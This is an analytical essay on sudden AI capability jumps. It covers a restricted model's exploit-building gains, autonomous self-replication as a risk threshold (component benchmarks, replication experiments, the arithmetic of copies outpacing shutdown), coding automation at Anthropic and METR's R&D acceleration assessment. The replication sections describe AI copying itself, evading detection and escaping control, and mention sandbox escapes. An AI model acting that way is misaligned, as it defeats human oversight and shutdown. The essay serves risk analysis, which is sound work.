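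CyberGym counts a program crash as a success, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score on it. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to newer tests, several of which require a working exploit rather than just a crash.

Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser shows the same contrast. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview the crashes Opus 4.6 had found, in a version of the browser without some of its usual defences, and Mythos Preview reliably produced working exploits. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors.

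The evidence for a jump in exploitation is therefore fairly strong, though the size of the jump is uncertain. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is three months.

### Recorded flaws and the money spent on finding them

There is no good, unsaturated public benchmark for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI counted the flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their software. The number rated high or critical was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times that level in May. These counts will probably grow, because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

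Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. If returns are constant, an organisation that searches 3.6 times as hard with the same model finds 3.6 times as many flaws. Nobody has published how much these organisations spent on searching in 2025, so the counts can't show how much of the rise came from the better model.

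In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding problems. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. The result could mean that earlier models were about as good at finding flaws, or that curl had few left to find.

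Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free access, which may have made them less critical.

A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closest, although it also gives credit for exploitation. Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 77% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 62%. This suggests a real but moderate gain in finding flaws.

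### How a few months could change what attackers can do

An attack on a company's network takes many steps, and it fails if any step fails. The simpler of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks takes 32 steps to overcome. Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in its best attempt, and Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the q^r formula, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes in 3% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes in 27%. The gain of six percentage points per step looks modest on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but it turns an attack that almost always fails into one that succeeds after a few tries.

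Skill at exploitation also reduces the work of finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Suppose a model scanning for flaws raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. The engineer then spends 40 hours per real flaw. If the model first tests its own alarms and passes on only 60, including the same 50 real ones, that falls to 2.4 hours. The model has found no additional flaws, but it is much more useful to a small team. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

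Speed matters because attackers try to exploit a flaw before users install the repair. Suppose most users install a repair within 30 days of its release, and an attacker who studies the repair needs 40 days to build an exploit. Most users are then protected before the exploit is ready. Cutting the attacker's work to 35 days changes little, but cutting it to 20 leaves many users exposed. Epoch AI concludes that if Mythos-level models became widely available, developers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

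The simulated networks that Mythos Preview attacked had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Outside testers who used an early version found that it could not produce a new exploit against a properly configured, up-to-date system. These results support the claim that the model could break into small, poorly defended networks, but not that it could break into nearly anything.

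It is harder to judge whether the jump changed security in practice. In May, defenders had to deal with more than three months' worth of serious flaws at the 2025 rate, but the flaw counts do not show whether attacks increased. Sceptics point out that the public release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the stronger version, so nobody has seen what would happen if anyone could use it.

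Later models extended the lead only modestly. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs, Mythos 5 in 37% and Opus 4.8 in 17%. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further improvement in finding flaws.

Anthropic now treats the two skills differently. Since September it has let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but its safeguards still block riskier requests. Security organisations that want fewer restrictions can apply for the Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

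By Epoch AI's central estimates, an ordinary leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, or around August if other developers kept the lead that GPT-5.5 had. Restricting access therefore gave Anthropic's partners roughly four to seven months to repair their software before attackers could expect to use an equally strong model.

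## Autonomous replication as a threshold

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview and could switch the model off. A developer would lose that control over a model that had begun to replicate autonomously, which means obtaining money or computers, running copies of itself, and keeping those copies going without human help.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives METR's definition of autonomous replication. The system must be able to make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. It need not be able to steal its own parameters from its developer, because the definition is meant to cover models that have already leaked and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

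### Why developers drew a line here

The harm that most AI systems can do depends partly on how many copies people choose to run, and for how long. If a system can add copies by itself, that limit disappears. Kinniment and colleagues argue that one must then consider what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies might earn money to pay for more copies, or train stronger successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage on that scale. A small gain in ability that lets a system replicate therefore greatly increases the harm it could do, which is why developers treated replication as a threshold.

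Developers' safety frameworks list the capabilities that would call for stricter precautions. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all put self-replication at the highest level of risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has since made self-replication a "research category", an area that could pose risks of severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. Live in the Future, a website critical of these changes, says Anthropic dropped self-replication from one of its sets of capability thresholds in February 2026. If so, at least two developers loosened their rules on replication while test scores were rising.

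### The arithmetic of a conjunction

A system needs all the components of replication at once. If there are five and they are independent, its chance of success is the product of the five separate chances:

whole = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The table shows what happens when all five improve together, and what happens when four improve but the fifth stays at 2%.

| Success on each improving component | Whole, if all five improve | Whole, if one stays at 2% |
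|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 59% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 77% | 1.6% |

If every component gains ten percentage points a year starting from 50%, the whole gains about 5 points in the first year and 26 in the fourth, using the q^r formula with r = 5.

The right-hand column is more misleading. In its last row, the components succeed 76% of the time on average, but the whole task succeeds less than 2% of the time. If success on the fifth component then rises from 2% to 80%, success on the whole task rises to 65%. Someone who tracked only the whole task would see years of near-zero success and then a jump, even though four of the five components had improved steadily.

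Real components are not fully independent. A system that is good at noticing its own mistakes will do better on all of them, so success on the whole task is more likely than the product of their success rates. Retries also help. If a single try at a component works only 63% of the time, allowing three tries at each raises success on the whole task to 77%. But outside a test, a system may get fewer tries because a failed one may alert somebody.

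### Scores on the components

In 2023, METR gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they managed many steps of the harder ones. In 2024, OpenAI found that GPT-4o also completed some substeps but scored 0% on the replication tasks in 100 trials.

A score of zero on the whole task offers limited reassurance, because a system can fail every trial even if it often succeeds at each component. A system that completed each of five components 40% of the time would complete the whole task about 1% of the time, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing all 100 trials.

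The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the components of autonomous replication separately. It has 20 evaluations, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of them over time. They cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

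The models did best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, but struggled to replicate onto the compute and keep their access to it. The same average success rate across stages can give very different chances of completing all of them. If four independent stages each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed 13% of the time, the highest rate possible with that average. With two stages at 90% and the others at 40% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but all four would succeed only 6% of the time. Anyone forecasting full replication should therefore watch the weakest stage more closely than the average.

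### Tests of the whole

Other researchers have tested replication from start to finish in simplified settings. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave each of 32 AI systems ten attempts to make a separate, working copy of itself on a machine it could already reach. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

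They saw no success in models that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, and took this as evidence of a threshold. But a system that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. The apparent threshold may partly be the level at which success became common enough to show up in ten attempts.

The scores then rose fast. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a May 2026 study in which Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% success within twelve months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. If the task had five equally hard components, Anthropic's models improved from about 57% to 96% on each. That is close to the rise in the table above, so success on the whole task can rise sharply without a sharp rise on any component, though the components must still improve fairly quickly. In log-odds, the gain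 was more than twice as fast as METR's curve implies for software tasks of a fixed length, but a single task can change faster than that curve, which averages over many tasks.

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports that university researchers have also built a self-sustaining prototype that runs on open-weight models.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication on cheap household devices, but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole sequence. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman's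 rough estimate is that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Critics doubted that this was replication. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the simulated devices required no login, so they describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. They also acknowledge that the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server.

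That last point is a serious gap because a replicator has to fit on the machines it spreads to. GLM-5.2 was capable enough but too large, while the smaller models fitted but made too many mistakes. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. In the table's terms, the components were strong separately, but no single model yet had all of them.

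### Replacement before shutdown

Making one copy is not enough for a population to last. Each copy must, on average, produce more than one successful replacement before someone shuts it down. Call that average R. It works much like the reactor's k: below 1 the population dies out, and above 1 it grows. In a simple model,

R = attempts before shutdown × chance that an attempt succeeds

The chance of success depends on the model's ability and on how well people protect their machines. The number of attempts depends on how long a copy survives, which depends on how fast defenders react. The next table shows the skill a model would need for R to reach 1 if each attempt has five independent, equally hard components.

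| Attempts before shutdown | Success needed per attempt | Success needed on each component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 83% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 96% |
| fewer than 1 | impossible | impossible |

Suppose defenders halve the average life of a copy, cutting its attempts from 5 to 2.5. To compensate, the model's success rate on every component must rise from 72% to 83%. If success rates rise ten points a year, the faster response delays the crossing of the threshold by about a year. If defenders shut down copies so quickly that the average copy makes less than one attempt, no improvement in success rates can lift R above 1. The same model could therefore be above the threshold on neglected household devices and far below it in a well-run data centre.

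Crossing the threshold might not look dramatic. With R = 0.9, an initial 100 copies lead to about 1,000 in total before they die out. With R = 1.1, the 100 become about 260 after ten generations and 11,700 after fifty. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. If the copies doubled every four days without interference, their number would grow by about 19% a day, and defenders would have to remove the average copy within about six days to stop the growth. Zhou and Freeman also point out that such a system would have no central off switch.

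Growth would eventually stop. As copies fill the suitable machines, or owners repair them, attempts succeed less often and R falls. If R starts at 2, it drops to 1 once half of the machines are occupied or repaired.

The condition is different for a system that rents its computers, because its copies survive only while they can pay. A copy that earns 90% of its rent uses up its savings and stops. One that earns 110% can save enough in ten months to pay for another copy's first month. A modest gain in usefulness therefore separates decline from growth. Cloud companies and banks defend against such systems by checking their customers' identities, and RepliBench includes simplified versions of these checks.

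The strongest models are also harder to copy unnoticed because of their size. Security experts interviewed by Live Science said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. A more capable model may succeed more often per attempt but make fewer attempts before someone notices it, so R need not rise steadily with capability.

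### How much warning component tests give

Measuring the components of replication can make the late, sudden rise in end-to-end success foreseeable. METR's researchers chose tasks that they thought were easier than full replication, so that a system able to replicate would almost certainly pass most of them. They also wanted the indicators to be varied enough that an improvement in one ability would not make all the scores "change abruptly". The strategy has worked fairly well. RepliBench scores were already rising when end-to-end success was still rare, and anyone who multiplied the component scores together had reason to expect a steep climb in end-to-end success.

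Tests of the best closed models can give more warning. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind them. If replication first becomes possible in a closed model whose parameters are secure, the developer can still cut it off, and defenders may have several months before anyone can download an equally capable model. Small models with the same capability, which fit on more machines, arrive even later.

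But this warning is reliable only if the tests are. A failed test can understate what a model could do with more training or better tools, so Kinniment and colleagues would not rule out replication by the next generation of models, even though their agents had failed most of the tasks. Passing can also mislead, by overstating what a model would do in the real world. AISI says that its evaluations are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting, where a system would have to carry out several actions in sequence without being detected.

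Whether a model would try to replicate is a separate question. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, but Pan and colleagues report cases in scenarios they built to test whether a system would copy itself without explicit instructions. A model would not need any such tendency if a person told it to spread. As of October 2026, Anthropic had seen no replicator operating fully outside human control, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026).

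Even perfect component tests would measure only the model's contribution to R. R also depends on how long a copy would survive, which depends on how quickly owners notice strange activity, whether cloud companies share information, and how many neglected devices remain online. Fermi could measure his pile as it approached the critical size, but researchers cannot safely measure R on the open internet because they would have to release the copies to do so. They can, however, rehearse some of the defenders' work in closed networks.

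## Coding agents and the share of work AI can do

An AI system can replicate itself only if it can do every part of the task, but in an ordinary job people can do the parts it can't. AI can therefore take over a job piece by piece, and it may do so much faster or slower than its test scores improve. The best-documented example is programming at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's code

Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs itself. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In September it wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to the stock-market filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

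The amount of code grew too. Engineers merged about the same number of lines a day from 2021 to 2024, then 2.5 times as many by the end of 2025, 5.8 times as many in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as many in the second. For the third quarter, the filing gives more than 45 times the 2024 level. That would be a far bigger increase than in any earlier quarter, so the filing's figure probably doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier ones. Anthropic's leaders have sometimes counted scripts and experimental code as well as merged code, and the filing's figure may include them too.

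Anthropic's broad capability index rose much more evenly than the share of code. The line through its record-setting models climbed about 17 points between February 2025 and May 2026, and Mythos Preview was about 6 points above it. But some individual tests moved as abruptly as the share of code. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, scores went from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. The share of code and the CORE-Bench score are both percentages, which tend to follow an S-curve.

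The share of code is also a poor measure of how much of the engineers' earlier work Claude has taken over. If engineers merge 8 times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times as much as they used to merge in total. Engineers are surely not typing more than before, and one told the company in May that they had last written code about five months earlier. Anthropic says that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, and that its records miss some of Claude's work. Even so, at least seven of every eight lines exceed what the company would have produced at its old rate.

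To measure the share of work more directly, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, and Claude rated how much of the work AI did, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. A large group of tasks may therefore have been just below the "AI leads" level and crossed it within the same few months.

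### When it pays to hand over a task

A gradual improvement in reliability can produce a rapid change in what people delegate. Suppose a task takes an engineer h hours by hand, or c hours to explain to an agent and check afterwards. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails the engineer does the task by hand after all. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p)h hours on average, so it saves time only if

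p > c/h

If a two-hour task takes an hour to explain and check, delegating it saves time on average only when the agent's chance of success, p, is above 50%. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. Delegating the two-hour task would have wasted 29 minutes on average at the earlier rate and saved 31 minutes at the later one, so a sensible engineer would have gone from delegating no such tasks to delegating all of them.

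Across a whole company the change is less sudden, because some tasks take longer to check than others. If checking and explaining took only 15 minutes, delegation would already be worthwhile at a success rate of 12.5%. So companies delegate easily checked work to AI first. Delegation has a payoff threshold, as fast bullets do, but the threshold is different for each kind of task.

### The bottleneck formula

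Suppose that a piece of work takes one hour, and AI makes a share s of it nearly free. A person still has to spend 1 − s hours on the rest. In a full hour they can therefore do

output = 1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, from the study of how much a computer gains when one part of it gets faster. Automating 50% of the work at most doubles output. Automating 90% raises it at most 10 times, and 99% at most 100 times.

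The formula is the same as the one for the output of Fermi's pile below the critical size, with s in place of k. If the automated share rises from zero by 10 percentage points a year, output grows by only 11% in the first year and 20% in the fifth, but doubles in the ninth. By the end of the tenth, no human work remains to limit output. If the human share of the work instead halves every year, output doubles every year, just as the time horizon doubles when the error rate halves.

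The steep end also requires the automated work to take almost no time. If AI makes that work only ten times as fast, output is 1 / ((1 − s) + s/10), which never exceeds 10.

| Share of work automated | Output if that share is nearly free | Output if that share is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 90% | 10× | 5.3× |
| 99% | 100× | 9.2× |
| 100% | no limit | 10× |

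Here s is the share of working time that the tasks took before AI, so putting the 90% of Anthropic's code that Claude writes into the formula would not show that the company's engineers are ten times as productive. If they used to spend half their time writing code, cutting that time to zero would only double their output. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

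### Code review

Automation can also create human work. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became a new bottleneck. If each unit of output now needs n extra hours of human work, the limit becomes

output = 1 / (1 − s + n)

If using AI adds 0.1 hours of new human work (n) for each hour the work originally took, automating half of that work multiplies output by 1.67 instead of 2. Automating 99% multiplies it by about 9 instead of 100. New human work therefore reduces the gain from automation most when AI does nearly all of the original work.

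The best data on review outside the AI companies come from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes their study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, which let Chen and Stratton compare each firm before and after it adopted them. Adoption raised the amount of code by 44%, but the number of finished work items, such as features and repairs, rose by only 13.7%, and that estimate is borderline. The wait for a change to be approved grew by 56%.

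Firms moved people to review, the new bottleneck. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23% while labour spent on review rose by 43%. The number of reported bugs per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to have sacrificed speed to keep up their standards. Hiring more reviewers is hard because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. The simple formula gives the first result if AI makes about 37% of the work take no time and people have to do all the rest. The difference between the two results comes entirely from review, which many companies are trying to automate.

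About four fifths of the firms already have AI review tools, though people still do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company ran it on old code, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Working this way removes one delay, but it may make human review harder where people still want it, because reviewers work best on code they know.

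### Weak links and O-rings

The limit of 1/(1 − s) is strict because it assumes that more of the automated work is useless unless the human part keeps pace. Often it is worth something. A researcher who can't have more ideas can at least test each one more thoroughly. *How to AI?* explains that economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 it can't make up for it at all, as with left and right shoes. For values between 0 and 1, the limit on output becomes

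output = 1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, automating half of the work can multiply output by 4 instead of 2, and automating 90% can multiply it by 100 instead of 10. A small disagreement about σ therefore leads to a large one about the effects of automation. At σ = 1 or more, adding automated work can raise output without limit even while people still do some tasks.

Economists also study O-ring production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of work, one failed step makes the product worthless, so the overall chance of success is the chance of success at each step multiplied together, as in the formula q^r.

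Suppose nine of ten steps are automated and a person does the tenth with 99% reliability. If the AI would be 90% reliable at all ten steps, replacing the person lowers the chance of success from 38% to 35%. If the AI is 99% reliable at its nine steps but would be only 90% reliable at the tenth, replacing the person lowers the chance from 90% to 82%. An unreliable last step therefore reduces the chance of success more as the other steps improve. This gives a firm good reason to keep the person until AI is about as reliable at that step, which delays full automation and makes the change larger when it comes.

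The order of the steps matters as well. A job might have nine steps in a row, each of which takes a person 30 minutes. If AI can do the odd-numbered steps, and someone has to spend 10 minutes checking each unbroken stretch of AI work, the job takes 170 minutes of human time, down from 270 without AI. If AI then learns the four remaining steps one at a time, each new step saves 30 minutes of work and, because it joins two stretches, a 10-minute check.

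| Steps AI can do | Human time for the job | Output per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 270 minutes | 1× |
| 5 | 170 minutes | 1.6× |
| 6 | 130 minutes | 2.1× |
| 7 | 90 minutes | 3× |
| 8 | 50 minutes | 5.4× |
| 9 | 10 minutes | 27× |

Automating the last step brings a fivefold gain, although that step may be no harder for AI than the others. If the five steps that AI could do at first had been next to each other, the job would have taken 130 minutes instead of 170. A company may get more out of an unchanged model by rearranging its jobs, but because reorganising is disruptive, it may wait until AI can do one more step and the change is worthwhile. Productivity would then rise in larger jumps than capability.

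### What eight times the code is worth

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff could do with eight times the code. In his simplest model,

output = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half, the output of a researcher rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. This assumes that AI helps with nothing except code.

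Kwa then varied σ. If code and other work were strict complements, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because other work would by then fill all their time. An eightfold increase would be impossible in that model if people wrote only code worth writing. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for researchers to produce eight times the code. At σ = 2, a speed-up of less than five times is enough, because researchers choose to spend most of their time coding. Yet total output rises by almost the same factor in both cases, 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2.

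The range is narrow partly because M happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), where, as Kwa shows, σ has almost no effect. For the 45-fold increase reported in the company's filing, the same model gives 3.7 times the output at σ = 0.5 and more than 12 times at σ = 2. So even if the larger figure measured the same thing as the earlier one, we could infer less from it about how productive the researchers are.

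The main doubt is about the code itself. In an early METR experiment, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate was very rough. Kwa calculates a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, but his best guess is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he gives several reasons it might be too high. For example, people may write code because it has become fun, or build elaborate tools nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

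Data from other companies also suggest a lower figure. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, 1.44 times the code came with about 1.14 times the finished work, a β of 0.35. Robeco's *Code vs. ship* describes a US National Bureau of Economic Research paper in which developers with AI wrote or edited nearly four times as many files but released only 30% more software, a β of about 0.19. With these values, eight times the code would bring only 1.5 to 2.1 times the output. However, released software is not research, and Anthropic's staff have more practice with agents than most.

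People's own estimates vary just as much. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat too high. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff, who knew that developers tend to overestimate such gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

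These estimates are all far below the growth in code. From early 2025 to early 2026, Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, while the value of work in METR's survey rose by about half. A very steep rise in automated coding therefore led to a much smaller rise in useful output. The pace of AI research rises even less, because research also depends on compute.

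### Davidson's model of the gap

Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years comes from a 2023 model of the whole economy. The model ranks AI systems by effective compute and uses the gap between those two levels. The forecast covers only what AI is able to do. A company may still have to adapt a system to its work, and physical jobs such as mending a pipe would require connecting the AI to a robot.

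Nobody knows how wide the gap is. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson started from the roughly 10^24 operations used to train the systems of the time and an earlier central estimate that human-level AI would take 10^35. Those systems seemed far from able to do 20% of jobs, so he subtracted a few factors of ten to get nine as the widest gap. For the narrow end, he considered that the brains of more and less able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, and that less able people can still do plenty of jobs. His estimate runs from one factor of ten to nine, with the most weight around four.

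The time it takes to cross the gap is its width divided by the growth rate:

years = factors of ten in the gap / factors of ten gained per year

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Patel and Han estimate that better recipes add a factor of about 1.9, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. The table assumes that this growth continues and that the share of work AI can do rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap.

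| Share of work AI can do | Limit on output | Gap of 10× | Gap of 10,000× | Gap of a billion× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | start | start | start |
| 60% | 2.5× | 6 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 10× | 10.5 months | 3.5 years | 7.9 years |
| 99% | 100× | 11.9 months | 3.9 years | 8.9 years |
| 100% | no limit | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years |

With the same inputs, the transition takes one year if the gap is narrow and nine if it is wide. The last part is steep in each case, but going from 90% to 99% takes about six weeks with the narrow gap and a year with the wide one. Davidson's forecast is shorter than the four years in the middle column because he expected AI to attract more investment and speed up its own development. He set σ at about 0.67, which lets cheap AI work make up for much of what people still have to do.

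Coding at Anthropic suggests a narrow gap for at least one kind of work. Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent to over 80% in fifteen months. At the usual rate, effective compute would have grown about 18-fold in that time. But much of that code was extra output, and the rise depended on engineers first having agents like Claude Code. Writing code also suits AI unusually well, so other jobs would be spread over a wider range of effective compute even if each one changed as quickly.

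Davidson's model assumes that more effective compute always means more ability and that no new method suddenly makes the relation much steeper. It therefore can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, who thinks such a method is likely. It does show that a transition can be abrupt without a break in the inputs or in the relation between compute and ability, if the gap between the compute needed to automate some tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them is narrow.

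### The last human tasks

Some people who expect a smooth transition argue that humans will always do whatever AI can't yet do. If science consists of 100 tasks and AI can do 5, people do the other 95. Later, AI can do 15 and people do 85. The work speeds up a little each time AI takes on more tasks, but AI never abruptly starts doing science in place of people.

The argument that humans smooth the transition is convincing for most of the process, but it fails when the last tasks are automated, which is when smoothing would matter most. If 100 tasks take equally long, going from 5 automated tasks to 15 raises the limit on output by only 12%. Going from 85 to 95 triples it, because the people who did 15 tasks now have to do only 5. Once the last 5 are automated, the speed of the work no longer depends on how fast people think or whether they are awake.

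How abruptly the human share of work ends depends on whether AI becomes able to do the last tasks at about the same time. In many trades, those tasks are quite different from each other. *The Beautiful Bottleneck* imagines a chain of physiotherapy clinics that automates its advertising copy, then finds that it still needs a marketer, then an office assistant, and finally the physiotherapists. The same essay quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's takeover of tasks. If these bottlenecks disappear one at a time over many years, the human share shrinks gradually and output can grow at a fairly even rate.

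In research, the last tasks left to people may have more in common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decide what to do, while Claude decides how to do it. Many of the remaining human tasks therefore depend on one ability, the judgement to choose a good direction. An AI that acquired this judgement could take over many of those tasks at about the same time, much as a model's scores rise in every subject once it learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format.

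Anthropic has tested this ability in a limited way. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another Claude model compare Claude's next step with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 chose the better step 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test favours the AI because the researcher was known to have chosen poorly at those moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is therefore improving gradually, but it is still well below that of a researcher who is choosing well.

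A company can also reserve a task for people after AI can do it. In its filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering new rules to keep people in charge. The bottleneck formula would still apply under such rules. If oversight took 5% of the time the whole job used to take, output could rise at most 20-fold, however capable the AI became. If it took 1%, the limit would be 100-fold.

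## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Spending and compute produce AI systems, which can then help with AI research. This adds research labour that doesn't appear in charts of spending or chips. If it adds enough, capability can improve faster while compute and spending grow as before. In November 2026, an outside assessment of Anthropic and a report by OpenAI gave the first detailed evidence on whether this has begun.

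### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

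METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

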